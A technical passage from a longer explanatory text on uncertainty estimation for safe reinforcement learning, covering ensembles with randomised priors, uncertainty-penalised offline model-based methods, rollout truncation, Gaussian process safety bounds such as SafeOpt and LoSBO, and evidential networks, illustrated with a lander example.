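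One way to help ensemble members disagree in unfamiliar states is to give each member a randomised prior function, a second network with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum fₖ + pₖ, where pₖ is the fixed network and fₖ is the one that training adjusts. Suppose the priors of two members output 3 and −2 in a visited state whose true value is zero. Training adjusts the fₖ networks to output −3 and 2 there, so both sums are zero. In an unvisited state, the priors might output −1 and 4. Training has not adjusted the fₖ networks to cancel those outputs, so the members can disagree.

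For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure, with suitable noise added to the training data, gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks. The adjustable part may generalise in a way that cancels its prior even in unvisited states, and the designer has to choose how large to make the priors. In the 2019 grid test, adding priors widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar states. Priors do not help with a faulty sensor, because members with different priors still fit the same false readings.

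### Shared and independent targets

Ensembles of value functions can also lose disagreement when their members share a training target. Suppose the lander always moves from state A to state B without a reward, future rewards are not discounted, and three members value B at 2, 6 and 10. If each member uses its own estimate of B as the target for A, they will also value A at 2, 6 and 10. Many algorithms instead give all members one cautious target, such as the mean minus one standard deviation, which is about 2.7 here. All three then learn 2.7 for A. This estimate is low, as intended, but the members no longer disagree about A, even though the future is as uncertain from A as from B.

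Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found in *Why So Pessimistic?* that shared targets can even make the estimates optimistic. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Caution matters there because the agent cannot try an attractive action and discover that it is bad.

The proof concerns very wide networks. In simplified notation, the vector d holds the differences in one-step predictions that come from the members' starting weights, and the matrix B describes how these differences carry back from later states to earlier ones. With independent targets, the penalty is the standard deviation of Bd, which cannot be negative. With shared targets, the penalty is B multiplied by the standard deviations of d, which can be negative because some entries of B can be. For example, if a row of B is (1, −0.8) and the standard deviations are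 0.5 and 1, the shared-target penalty is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and subtracting it raises the value estimate. If the two differences are independent, the penalty with independent targets is √(0.25 + 0.64), or about 0.94.

Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems, set aside any in which the estimates might diverge, and found 221 where shared targets produced a bonus for at least one state. They then compared shared and independent targets on simulated mazes, using programs that differed by only two lines. With independent targets, an ensemble of 64 networks scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two hardest mazes, where the previous best scores were 39.6 and 47.5. Shared targets failed completely on the mazes.

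Ensembles with shared layers, which had worked on the simple grid, failed in the mazes at most settings. The successful versions subtracted four or eight standard deviations instead of one, a scale found by trial and error. Independent targets were not enough when the recordings contained only a narrow range of behaviour, such as an expert's. With no examples of poor actions, the members had little basis for predicting the value of such actions, and Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a separate penalty for leaving the data.

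### Planners that find the model's errors

A dynamics model can be accurate in nearly every case and still be unsafe to plan with. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans for landing. The model correctly predicts that 990 of them would succeed and earn 10 points. The other ten would crash, but the model predicts an unusually smooth landing worth 12 points. A planner that picks the highest predicted reward will therefore crash every time, even though a plan picked at random would crash only 1% of the time.

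Screening out uncertain plans helps less than one might expect. If disagreement exposes nine of the ten bad plans, a random choice among the rest would crash about 0.1% of the time. But the planner would pick the remaining bad plan, on which the members are wrongly confident. A thorough search can therefore turn an uncommon detection failure into a crash. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically, and that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety.

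Researchers call this model exploitation. It also affects policies trained on rollouts, which are sequences of steps simulated by the model. Training strengthens any behaviour that earns a high simulated return, even when the return is high only because the model is wrong.

### Subtracting uncertainty from reward

One defence is to make uncertain steps less attractive. Yu and colleagues did this for offline learning in *MOPO* (2020), short for "model-based offline policy optimization". In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which describes the method, the agent learns from the reward

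r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the uncertainty score and λ sets the price of uncertainty. Suppose a risky action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3, and a familiar one has a reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1 the risky action is ahead, 7 to 5.5. With λ = 2 the familiar action is ahead, 5 to 4.

In theory, u should be at least as large as the model's true error. In practice, MOPO uses the largest variance that any member predicts, which doesn't measure disagreement between members. MOReL, a similar method from the same year, uses the largest distance between any two members' predictions. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that MOReL also ends a rollout early when disagreement is high.

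The penalty can also keep an agent away from good options. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines, only one of which appears in the data. That machine pays out half the time. Disagreement is about ten times larger for the other machine, so an agent with a large enough λ never tries it, even if it would pay out every time. This may be acceptable for a safety system, but it means that a low return does not necessarily indicate a poor uncertainty score.

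### How well the scores tracked real errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared uncertainty scores with the models' errors on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and a one-legged hopper. In the first test, they trained models on one policy's recordings and tested them on recordings from other policies. In the second, they trained policies inside the model without an uncertainty penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They replayed those policies' actions in the real simulator to measure the model's error at each step.

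The table gives rank correlations between score and error, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Score | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the combined prediction | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest distance between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
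| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The simplest score, which includes both disagreement and the members' predicted variances, had the highest rank correlation in every column. But on HalfCheetah, all of the useful scores became less reliable when the policy exploited the model, which is when an agent most needs them. Their reliability barely dropped on Hopper.

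MOPO's score also benefited from these simulators being deterministic. Without real randomness, a large predicted variance mostly marks places where the model fits badly. In gusty wind, it could also reflect the randomness of the wind.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the scores detected the largest prediction errors. For the top 1% of errors, the standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 0.25. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds, so most alarms would have been false despite the high AUROC. The scores were better at detecting prediction errors than distance from the training data, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.79 for the top 10% of cases. Some simulated states were far from any recording but still easy to predict, and the ensemble gave them low scores.

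The scale of the scores was much less reliable than their ranking. Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on each data set and found values of λ from 0.21 to 39.08, whereas the original MOPO experiments had tried only 1 and 5. Scores based on a maximum also tend to grow as members are added, so a λ or an alarm threshold chosen for five networks may not suit ten.

### When to trust a simulated rollout

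Recent work relies more on stopping rollouts where the model becomes unreliable. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) defines a "certain area" as the states and actions whose epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. A rollout stops when it leaves this area. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner for a simulated arm did worse than the policy it was meant to improve until the researchers added a similar cut-off.

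Small errors can still add up in regions where the ensemble is certain. Infoprop, a method from *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), handles this accumulation separately. When particles switch between members, as in PETS, disagreement enters the rollout as if it were randomness in the environment, and the predicted paths spread too widely. Infoprop merges the members' predictions into one estimate of the environment's own randomness. It treats the remaining disagreement as noise in a communication channel, adds up the information lost at each step, and stops the rollout when the total passes a second threshold.

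Frauenknecht and colleagues describe two uses on harder problems. In one, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. In the other, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they train a filter that replaces an agent's action if simulated rollouts lead to a failure or leave the region where the model's predictions are certain. They report that the filter reduced failures during learning a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures, though it offers no strict guarantee.

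Ni and colleagues removed both the uncertainty penalty and the usual fixed limit on rollout length. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 dynamics models and ends a rollout only when their disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the training data. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 steps, and in some tasks at least 512. MOPO's rollouts lasted at most five steps.

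Stopping rollouts at a stricter disagreement threshold made the results much worse. On 12 locomotion tasks, where 100 is about expert level, the average score fell from 80.1 with the threshold at the training maximum to 22.5 with it at the 90th percentile. When a rollout stops, the algorithm replaces the remaining rewards with a value estimate, which tends to be too high without a penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, this estimate has a weight of 95% if the rollout stops after five steps but only 5% after 300. Stopping early therefore replaced a fairly good dynamics model with a worse value function, so the best threshold depended on the value estimate used after stopping.

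Penalties can still be useful despite NEUBAY's results. Adding a small one left the average on those 12 tasks almost unchanged, at 80.4, and a large one reduced it to 57.4, but on one hopper data set a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In a set of maze tasks, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best competing method with a dynamics model. Reducing the ensemble to five models lowered the locomotion average to 65.9. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each data set by checking performance in the real environment, which is common in this field, but an engineer who cannot test freely could not do this.

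The thresholds do not transfer between systems. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) measures the variance across five heads, and the same rule gave a threshold of 0.081 for one simulated robot and 0.133 for another.

Cutting rollouts short also does not correct errors that the ensemble members share. Infoprop's merging step assumes that the members' predictions are unbiased within the certain area, so that their errors average out. If all the members overestimate how well the same manoeuvre works there, disagreement stays low, the rollout continues, and the policy learns to use the manoeuvre.

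## Gaussian processes and their confidence bounds

An ensemble fails to flag unfamiliar states where its members happen to extrapolate in the same way. A Gaussian process is more reliable because, with the usual choice of model, its variance rises with distance from the training data, at a rate the engineer can set. Under certain assumptions, the variance also gives provable error bounds, which researchers have used to decide which states a robot may enter. But engineers cannot fully check those assumptions with data from familiar states.

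### Regression with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the value f(x) at every input x as random, and the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Two choices define it: a mean function, which is often zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), also called the squared exponential:

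k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

Here s² is the variance before any data arrive, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between function values falls as their inputs get farther apart. The correlation is 0.61 for inputs one length-scale apart and 0.01 for inputs three length-scales apart.

Suppose an engineer has n measurements y of the function, each with noise of variance σₙ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and k(x) the list of kernel values between those inputs and a new input x. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, review how the data update the distribution. The new mean and variance are

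μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(x).

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a reduction due to the data. It represents epistemic uncertainty about f, and adding the noise variance σₙ² gives the predictive variance of the next measurement. In a dynamics model, x is the state and action, and engineers often fit a separate Gaussian process to each component of the next state.

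The measured outcomes y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance. Suppose the model predicts that a burst of the lander's main engine will add 1.0 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the changed engine adds 2.0 m/s, which is ten standard deviations from the prediction. Adding this outcome to the data lowers the variance at that state by as much as an ordinary outcome would, because the model has one more measurement there. An alarm that uses only σ² therefore becomes less likely to sound after the surprise. To detect the surprise, the engineer has to use a prediction-error score, which compares y with μ.

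This holds only while the hyperparameters s, ℓ and σₙ stay fixed. Engineers usually choose them by maximising the probability of the data, which is equivalent to minimising

yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y + log det(K + σₙ²I).

Surprising outcomes increase the first term of the objective, so refitting after the odd burst can change the predictive variance. The fit might shorten the length-scale, which raises uncertainty away from the data, or it might increase the noise variance σₙ², which accounts for the surprise as turbulence. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the search can also return unreliable values, because the objective has local minima and the result depends on the starting point.

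### A length-scale that silences the alarm

For example, with s² = 1 and one noiseless observation at x = 0, the variance at distance d from the observation is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

| Distance from the observation | Variance with ℓ = 1 | Variance with ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the first model raises an alarm at distances of 0.83 or more, and the second only at 2.5 or more. If the true length-scale is 1, an error of 0.8 at distance 1 is ordinary. The second model, with ℓ = 3, gives a standard deviation of 0.32 there, so it assigns a low probability to an error that large, yet it raises no alarm.

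If the lander's response varies faster at steep tilts than near upright, a length-scale fitted to upright flights will be too long for the tilts where a warning matters. As with the straight-line model earlier, more data from familiar states may not reveal this mistake. The variance also levels off at s², so it cannot rank unfamiliar states that are more than a few length-scales from the data.

### Bounds that hold everywhere at once

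If the prior is correct, f(x) lies within two standard deviations of the mean about 95% of the time at any one input. An agent that relies on the bound in every state it considers needs all of these intervals to hold at once. If the errors at 100 inputs were independent, the chance of that would be only 0.6%. Errors at neighbouring inputs are correlated, so the true probability is higher, but it can still be far below 95%. The 95% is also an average over functions drawn from the prior, whereas an engineer has one fixed system, which may be unusual.

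A safety guarantee therefore needs a multiplier βₜ for which

P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for all x and all t ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the acceptable chance that the bound ever fails. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a result that goes back to a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

R describes the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance assumed in the regression. We can compute the determinant from the inputs. B is an upper bound on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that can be built from the kernel.

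Roughly, this norm is large for functions that are large or that vary quickly compared with the kernel. For example, with an RBF kernel with s² = 1 and ℓ = 1, and two points half a unit apart, a function that equals 1 at both points must have a norm of at least 1.03, while one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second must have a norm of at least 4.1. Choosing B therefore means assuming a limit on how steep the unknown function can be, including in places without data.

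### Admitting only states judged safe

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses such bounds in SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a system without trying unsafe ones. A setting x is safe if its unknown value f(x) is at least a threshold h. The algorithm starts from a few settings that the engineer knows to be safe. It also assumes a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving a distance d changes f by at most Ld.

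At each step, SafeOpt computes a lower bound on f from the Gaussian process, keeping the tightest bound found so far. It admits a new setting x′ if some setting x that it has already admitted satisfies

lower bound at x − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the threshold h is 0.5, L is 2 and the lower bound at a safe setting is 0.8. The algorithm can then admit every setting within 0.15 of that setting. Among the admitted settings that might be the best or might allow it to admit more, it tries the most uncertain one. The measurement tightens the bounds, and the process repeats. Settings outside the admitted set stay off-limits until there is evidence that they are safe, so high uncertainty there prevents a trial instead of triggering a warning.

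An agent cannot jump between states the way an optimiser can jump between settings. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds two conditions. The agent must be able to reach a new state from those it has already accepted as safe, and to return to them through safe states. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe.

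Turchetta and colleagues tested the algorithm with a simulated rover on a height map of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a crater in one corner and a steep hill in another. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm used a limit of 25° to leave a margin. In 525 iterations it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. When the algorithm ignored the need to return, the rover soon got stuck. A version that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and then attempted an unsafe action. The researchers had to tune the kernel's hyperparameters to get both safety and useful exploration, and a rover on an unknown planet could not do this tuning by trial and error.

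Turchetta and colleagues also did not use the β from their own theorem. The theorem sets the number of standard deviations at the square root of 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ), where B limits the squared norm and γₜ measures how much t observations can reveal. With B = 1, γₜ = 1 and δ = 5%, this is about 90 standard deviations at the first step, a band so wide that the rover would hardly move. They fixed β at 2 instead, explaining that they aimed for safety in each iteration separately, not in all iterations together.

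### When β is a guess

This substitution was standard practice. Fiedler and colleagues list implementations of SafeOpt and related algorithms that set the multiplier to 2, 3 or 4, and they knew of none before theirs that used a valid bound. The proof does not hold with a constant multiplier, so they ran simulations to test whether using one also causes failures.

The first experiment used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 data sets from each function, with 100 noisy measurements per set. The Gaussian process had the correct kernel and length-scale. With β = 2, the function left the confidence band at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate varied greatly from one function to another.

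They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The table compares the constant with the valid formula at three values of B, using δ = 1%. Final performance is how far the best setting found had climbed from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
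| Constant, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs was below 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and for one function the rate was over 13%. The correct B removed the failures but also prevented almost a third of the runs from beginning to explore.

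A wrong length-scale also caused unsafe runs. For a Gaussian process with a length-scale four times too long, the paper reports that 12.57% of all runs were unsafe, but only 9.43% (943 of 10,000) for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The finding that an overly long length-scale leads to unsafe runs is consistent with the one-observation example.

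Fiedler and colleagues see finding the right B as the main obstacle. Several exact expressions for the norm exist, but they require knowing the function itself. Numerical methods that work from samples of the function generally give lower limits on the norm, while a guarantee needs an upper limit. The engineer can't tune B by trial and error either, because even the first trial has to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) restated this conclusion for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, writing that established engineering knowledge does not currently yield a reliable limit on the norm.

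A constant β can still be useful. Fiedler and colleagues accept that it has worked on real robots, and tuning it by experiment is reasonable if a few crashes are acceptable. The search is then cautious but has no guarantee. In a warning system, a β tuned this way is an ordinary alarm threshold, which engineers can also set from held-out data without assuming any kernel.

### A safety rule that ignores the variance

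The remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), changes only the rule for admitting settings. If a measurement at a safe setting x gave y, and the noise never exceeds E, the algorithm admits x′ when

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

With y = 0.8, E = 0.05, L = 2 and h = 0.5, it admits settings within 0.125 of x. These settings are certain to be safe, not just likely to be, because the true value at x is at least y − E and falls by at most L times the distance from x. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which admitted setting to try next, but its variance is not used to decide what is safe. A wrong kernel or a poorly chosen β can therefore slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

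In the same tests, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.90%. It beat the valid version of SafeOpt even when that version had the correct norm. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do for an unknown system.

L has to come from physics or a detailed simulation, because estimating it on the real system would require trials already known to be safe. If L is too small, the guarantee fails. If it is five times too large, the admitted distance in the example shrinks from 0.125 to 0.025. The noise limit is also an assumption, since normally distributed noise has no maximum. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could. Still, an engineer can explain what L means and argue about its value, which is hard to do with an RKHS norm.

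Like SafeOpt, LoSBO checks settings on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, keeps the same safety rule without the grid. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) applies the Lipschitz approach to tuning car controllers.

All of these guarantees assume that f stays the same. If the lander's engine changes, lower bounds based on measurements from the old engine apply to a function that no longer describes the craft, even if L or B was correct for that function.

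### Noise, sampled models and recovery

Research since 2025 has relaxed some of these assumptions, mostly the ones about noise. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) split the error into one part from incomplete exploration of the function and another from noisy data. They derive the second part for several kinds of noise, including noise for which only the variance is known.

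The bound is much wider when less is known about the noise. For a grid of 1,000 points at one time step with δ = 1%, their formula multiplies the noise part by about 5 if the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and by about 450 if only the variance is known. The first part of the bound still contains B, and the kernel must still be known, so the obstacle that Fiedler and colleagues identified remains.

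*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about the noise's distribution or independence. It limits the norms of both the noise and the function, and finds the tightest bounds consistent with those limits. Unlike σ², the width of these bounds depends on the measured outcomes. For a fixed setting of the noise parameter, the squared multiplier is the total norm allowed minus the norm needed to explain the data. Odd measurements need more norm to explain, so, perhaps surprisingly, they make the bounds narrower. If the data need more than the total allowed, no function fits the assumptions, so at least one assumption is false. Two bursts from nearly the same state that add 1.0 and 2.0 m/s could expose the changed engine in this way.

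Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the confidence band with M complete dynamics models drawn from a Gaussian process. They accept a policy only if it meets the safety constraint, with a margin, in every model. Unlike with the ensemble scores, a single model that predicts a violation is enough to reject the policy.

The proof requires at least one of the M models to be close to the truth everywhere, and the number needed grows extremely fast with B. For a system with eight state variables and δ = 1%, the formula gives a minimum of 250 models if B = 1 and 41 million if B = 2. Both figures are underestimates because they omit a term for how close the model must be. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover such small collections. They also built a version with neural-network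 ensembles and tested the approach on a real robot. The constraint limits only the expected cost of an episode, so a single episode can exceed the limit. Learning must also start from a policy that is safe under every initially plausible model.

A recovery shield only checks whether a backup controller could still rescue the agent after a proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to predict what happens if the learned policy acts once and the backup then takes over for N steps. If the system is likely enough to stay safe and return to a region where the backup can hold it indefinitely, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup acts immediately. The permitted risks add up over time, so a total limit of 1% over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step.

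Such a shield responds to danger more than to novelty, so it does not intervene in an unfamiliar state from which recovery is easy. Goodall and Belardinelli report no constraint violations on their simulated control tasks. Their guarantee requires a working backup controller and its safe region in advance, and a Gaussian process whose uncertainty is well calibrated. A length-scale that is too long would make a recovery that is going to fail look certain to succeed.

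### Kernels on learned features

All of these methods measure the distance between inputs directly. That can work for the lander's eight numbers but not for a camera image with 10,000 pixels. Shifting the image slightly can change thousands of pixels, while a small boulder on the landing site changes only a few.

Deep kernel learning first passes the input through a neural network g and then applies an ordinary kernel to the network's outputs, called features:

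k_deep(x, x′) = k(g(x), g(x′)).

Engineers usually train the network and the kernel's hyperparameters together. With one noiseless observation at x₀, the variance at x is 1 − exp(−‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖²/ℓ²), which depends only on the distance between features. If the network gives a different image the same features as x₀, which is called feature collapse, the variance at that image is zero, however different the two images are.

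Training can encourage the network to give different images the same features. Consider two images with the same outcome, y = 1, and a noise variance of 0.01. The training objective given earlier, which the fit tries to minimise, is 2.0 if their features are far apart and −2.9 if they coincide. Merging inputs that lead to the same outcome therefore lowers the objective. This is often desirable, since the position of a shadow, for example, has no effect on a landing. But the objective contains no term for images outside the training data.

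If every training landing took place on rock, whose colour varied without affecting the outcome, the network may learn to ignore colour, in effect giving it an infinite length-scale. A sheet of pale ice then gets the same features as rock at the same height and speed, so the variance stays low even though the craft slides on touchdown.

One remedy is to make the network preserve distances, so that inputs far apart also have features far apart:

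a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖, with a > 0.

Networks with residual layers can limit how much they shrink the distance between inputs. Each layer outputs x + r(x), its input plus a correction. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most c times the distance between the inputs, with c below 1, the layer keeps at least a fraction 1 − c of that distance. Ten layers with c = 0.1 keep at least about 35% of the original distance, but ten layers with c = 0.5 guarantee only about 0.1%.

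The remedy also conflicts with the reason for using a network. A continuous network that reduces 10,000 pixels to ten features must give some different images the same features. Preserving pixel distances would also bring back the original problem, in which a slight shift of the camera changes the pixel distance more than a boulder does. Deep kernels also weaken the case for the error bounds, because the proofs assume a kernel fixed in advance, whereas a deep kernel is learned from the same data as the predictions.

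## Evidential networks

An evidential network is a single network that outputs both a prediction and the amount of evidence behind it. It produces a warning score in one forward pass, without the several networks an ensemble needs or the suitable kernel a Gaussian process needs. The score can rank inputs well, but its scale depends largely on training settings, and collecting more data does not correct the scale.

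### A distribution over distributions

An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class, while an evidential classifier outputs a distribution over the possible sets of these probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) gives the standard formulation, in which a network for K classes outputs non-negative amounts of evidence e₁, …, e_K, and the Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = eₖ + 1. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S, where S is the sum of the parameters. The ratio K/S, called vacuity, is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence grows.

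Suppose the network predicts whether the lander will tip left or right. The parameters are 1 and 1 with no evidence, and 51 and 51 with 50 units of evidence for each side. The prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so the predictive entropy stays at 1 bit. But the added evidence reduces the mutual information from 0.28 to 0.007 bits and the vacuity from 1 to 0.02. A single network can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence from randomness in the outcome, such as that caused by gusty wind. Making this distinction otherwise takes several models.

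Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to numbers, such as the speed that a burst of the engine adds. Their network treats the outcome y as normally distributed with an unknown mean μ and variance σ². It outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, that describe what μ and σ² might be:

μ ~ Normal(m, σ²/ν), σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β).

Together these form a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution. The prediction is m, and ν acts as the number of imaginary observations behind it. When α is above 1, the two kinds of uncertainty are

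aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1),

epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

The second is the first divided by ν, just as the variance of an average of ν observations is the variance of one observation divided by ν.

Averaging over all possible values of μ and σ² gives the predictive distribution for y. This is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. It has centre m, 2α degrees of freedom and squared width

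w² = β(1 + ν)/(να).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this distribution's density at the recorded outcome, plus a penalty called the evidence regulariser:

λ|y − m|(2ν + α).

The penalty grows with both the error and the predicted evidence, so it discourages confident mistakes. Amini and colleagues report that the network is overconfident when the penalty weight λ is 0 and too uncertain when λ is large. On nine standard data sets, their method matched or beat dropout and ensembles on log-likelihood and ran in a quarter to a third of the time.

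### Equal fits with different uncertainty

The Student-t distribution depends on ν and β only through w², so different pairs of values can give exactly the same predictions. The table shows three such pairs, all with α = 3.

| ν | β | w² | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance | Penalty factor, 2ν + α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.33 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2 | 3.2 |
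| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2 | 23 |

All three rows fit any set of outcomes equally well. The data can determine the total variance, but not how much of it is epistemic. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 on epistemic variance would sound for the first two rows but not the third.

That leaves the choice to the regulariser, whose penalty is smaller for the first row whenever the prediction has any error, and would be smaller still with a lower ν. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that the loss therefore pushes ν towards zero regardless of the data. In the limit, the network would attribute all the variance to ignorance, even in a state with a million recordings.

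In practice ν does not reach zero, and Meinert and colleagues explain why its final value is often useful. The regulariser pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν falls further at inputs where the network learns slowly and the error stays large for longer. The interaction between ν and β in the loss slows this fall. The final value of ν therefore largely reflects how fast the network learned at a given input, mostly in the first rounds of training.

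Meinert and colleagues demonstrated this with 50 networks trained on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with noise of standard deviation 3 everywhere. The networks gave high epistemic uncertainty outside the range of the data, as Amini and colleagues had found. But the networks' noise estimate peaked at about 0.7, while the Student-t width w was close to 3. Meinert and colleagues recommend using w to estimate the noise and 1/√ν as a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty. They regard the method as a heuristic and consider only differences between inputs meaningful.

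For the lander, slow learning is a plausible but imperfect sign of an unfamiliar state. The network may learn rare, steep tilts slowly, and a high score there would be a useful warning. But it may also learn touchdown slowly, even from thousands of examples, because the speed changes abruptly when the legs hit the ground. In states without any data, the loss doesn't directly constrain ν, so its value depends on how the network extrapolates.

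### Uncertainty that data does not remove

Evidential classifiers have a related problem because recorded landings are labelled with whether the craft tipped left or right, but not with how uncertain the network should have been. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2022 that epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate and vanish in the limit, and that evidential training does not ensure this.

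Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in those proofs but reached a similar conclusion by another route. They showed that several evidential losses with different justifications are equivalent. Each one pulls the network towards a fixed target. With a uniform prior and a regulariser of weight λ, the best parameters for familiar inputs are

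αₖ = 1 + p(k | x)/λ,

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

If gusts tip the lander left or right equally often and λ = 0.01, the target parameters are 51 and 51, and the mutual information is 0.007 bits whether after a thousand landings or a million. With λ = 0.1, the targets are 6 and 6, and the mutual information is 0.058 bits for the same wind and data. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, larger training sets improved accuracy but left the average epistemic uncertainty almost unchanged.

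To explain why such networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs, Shen and colleagues compare them to energy-based detectors, which learn to give familiar inputs a high total score and leave others lower. In an evidential network, the total evidence serves as this score, with a target of 1/λ on familiar data. Consistent with this, detection on CIFAR-10 was best at λ = 0.0001, the smallest of the four values they tried. A λ chosen this way helps rank inputs by familiarity, but it is unrelated to how much the network has learned.

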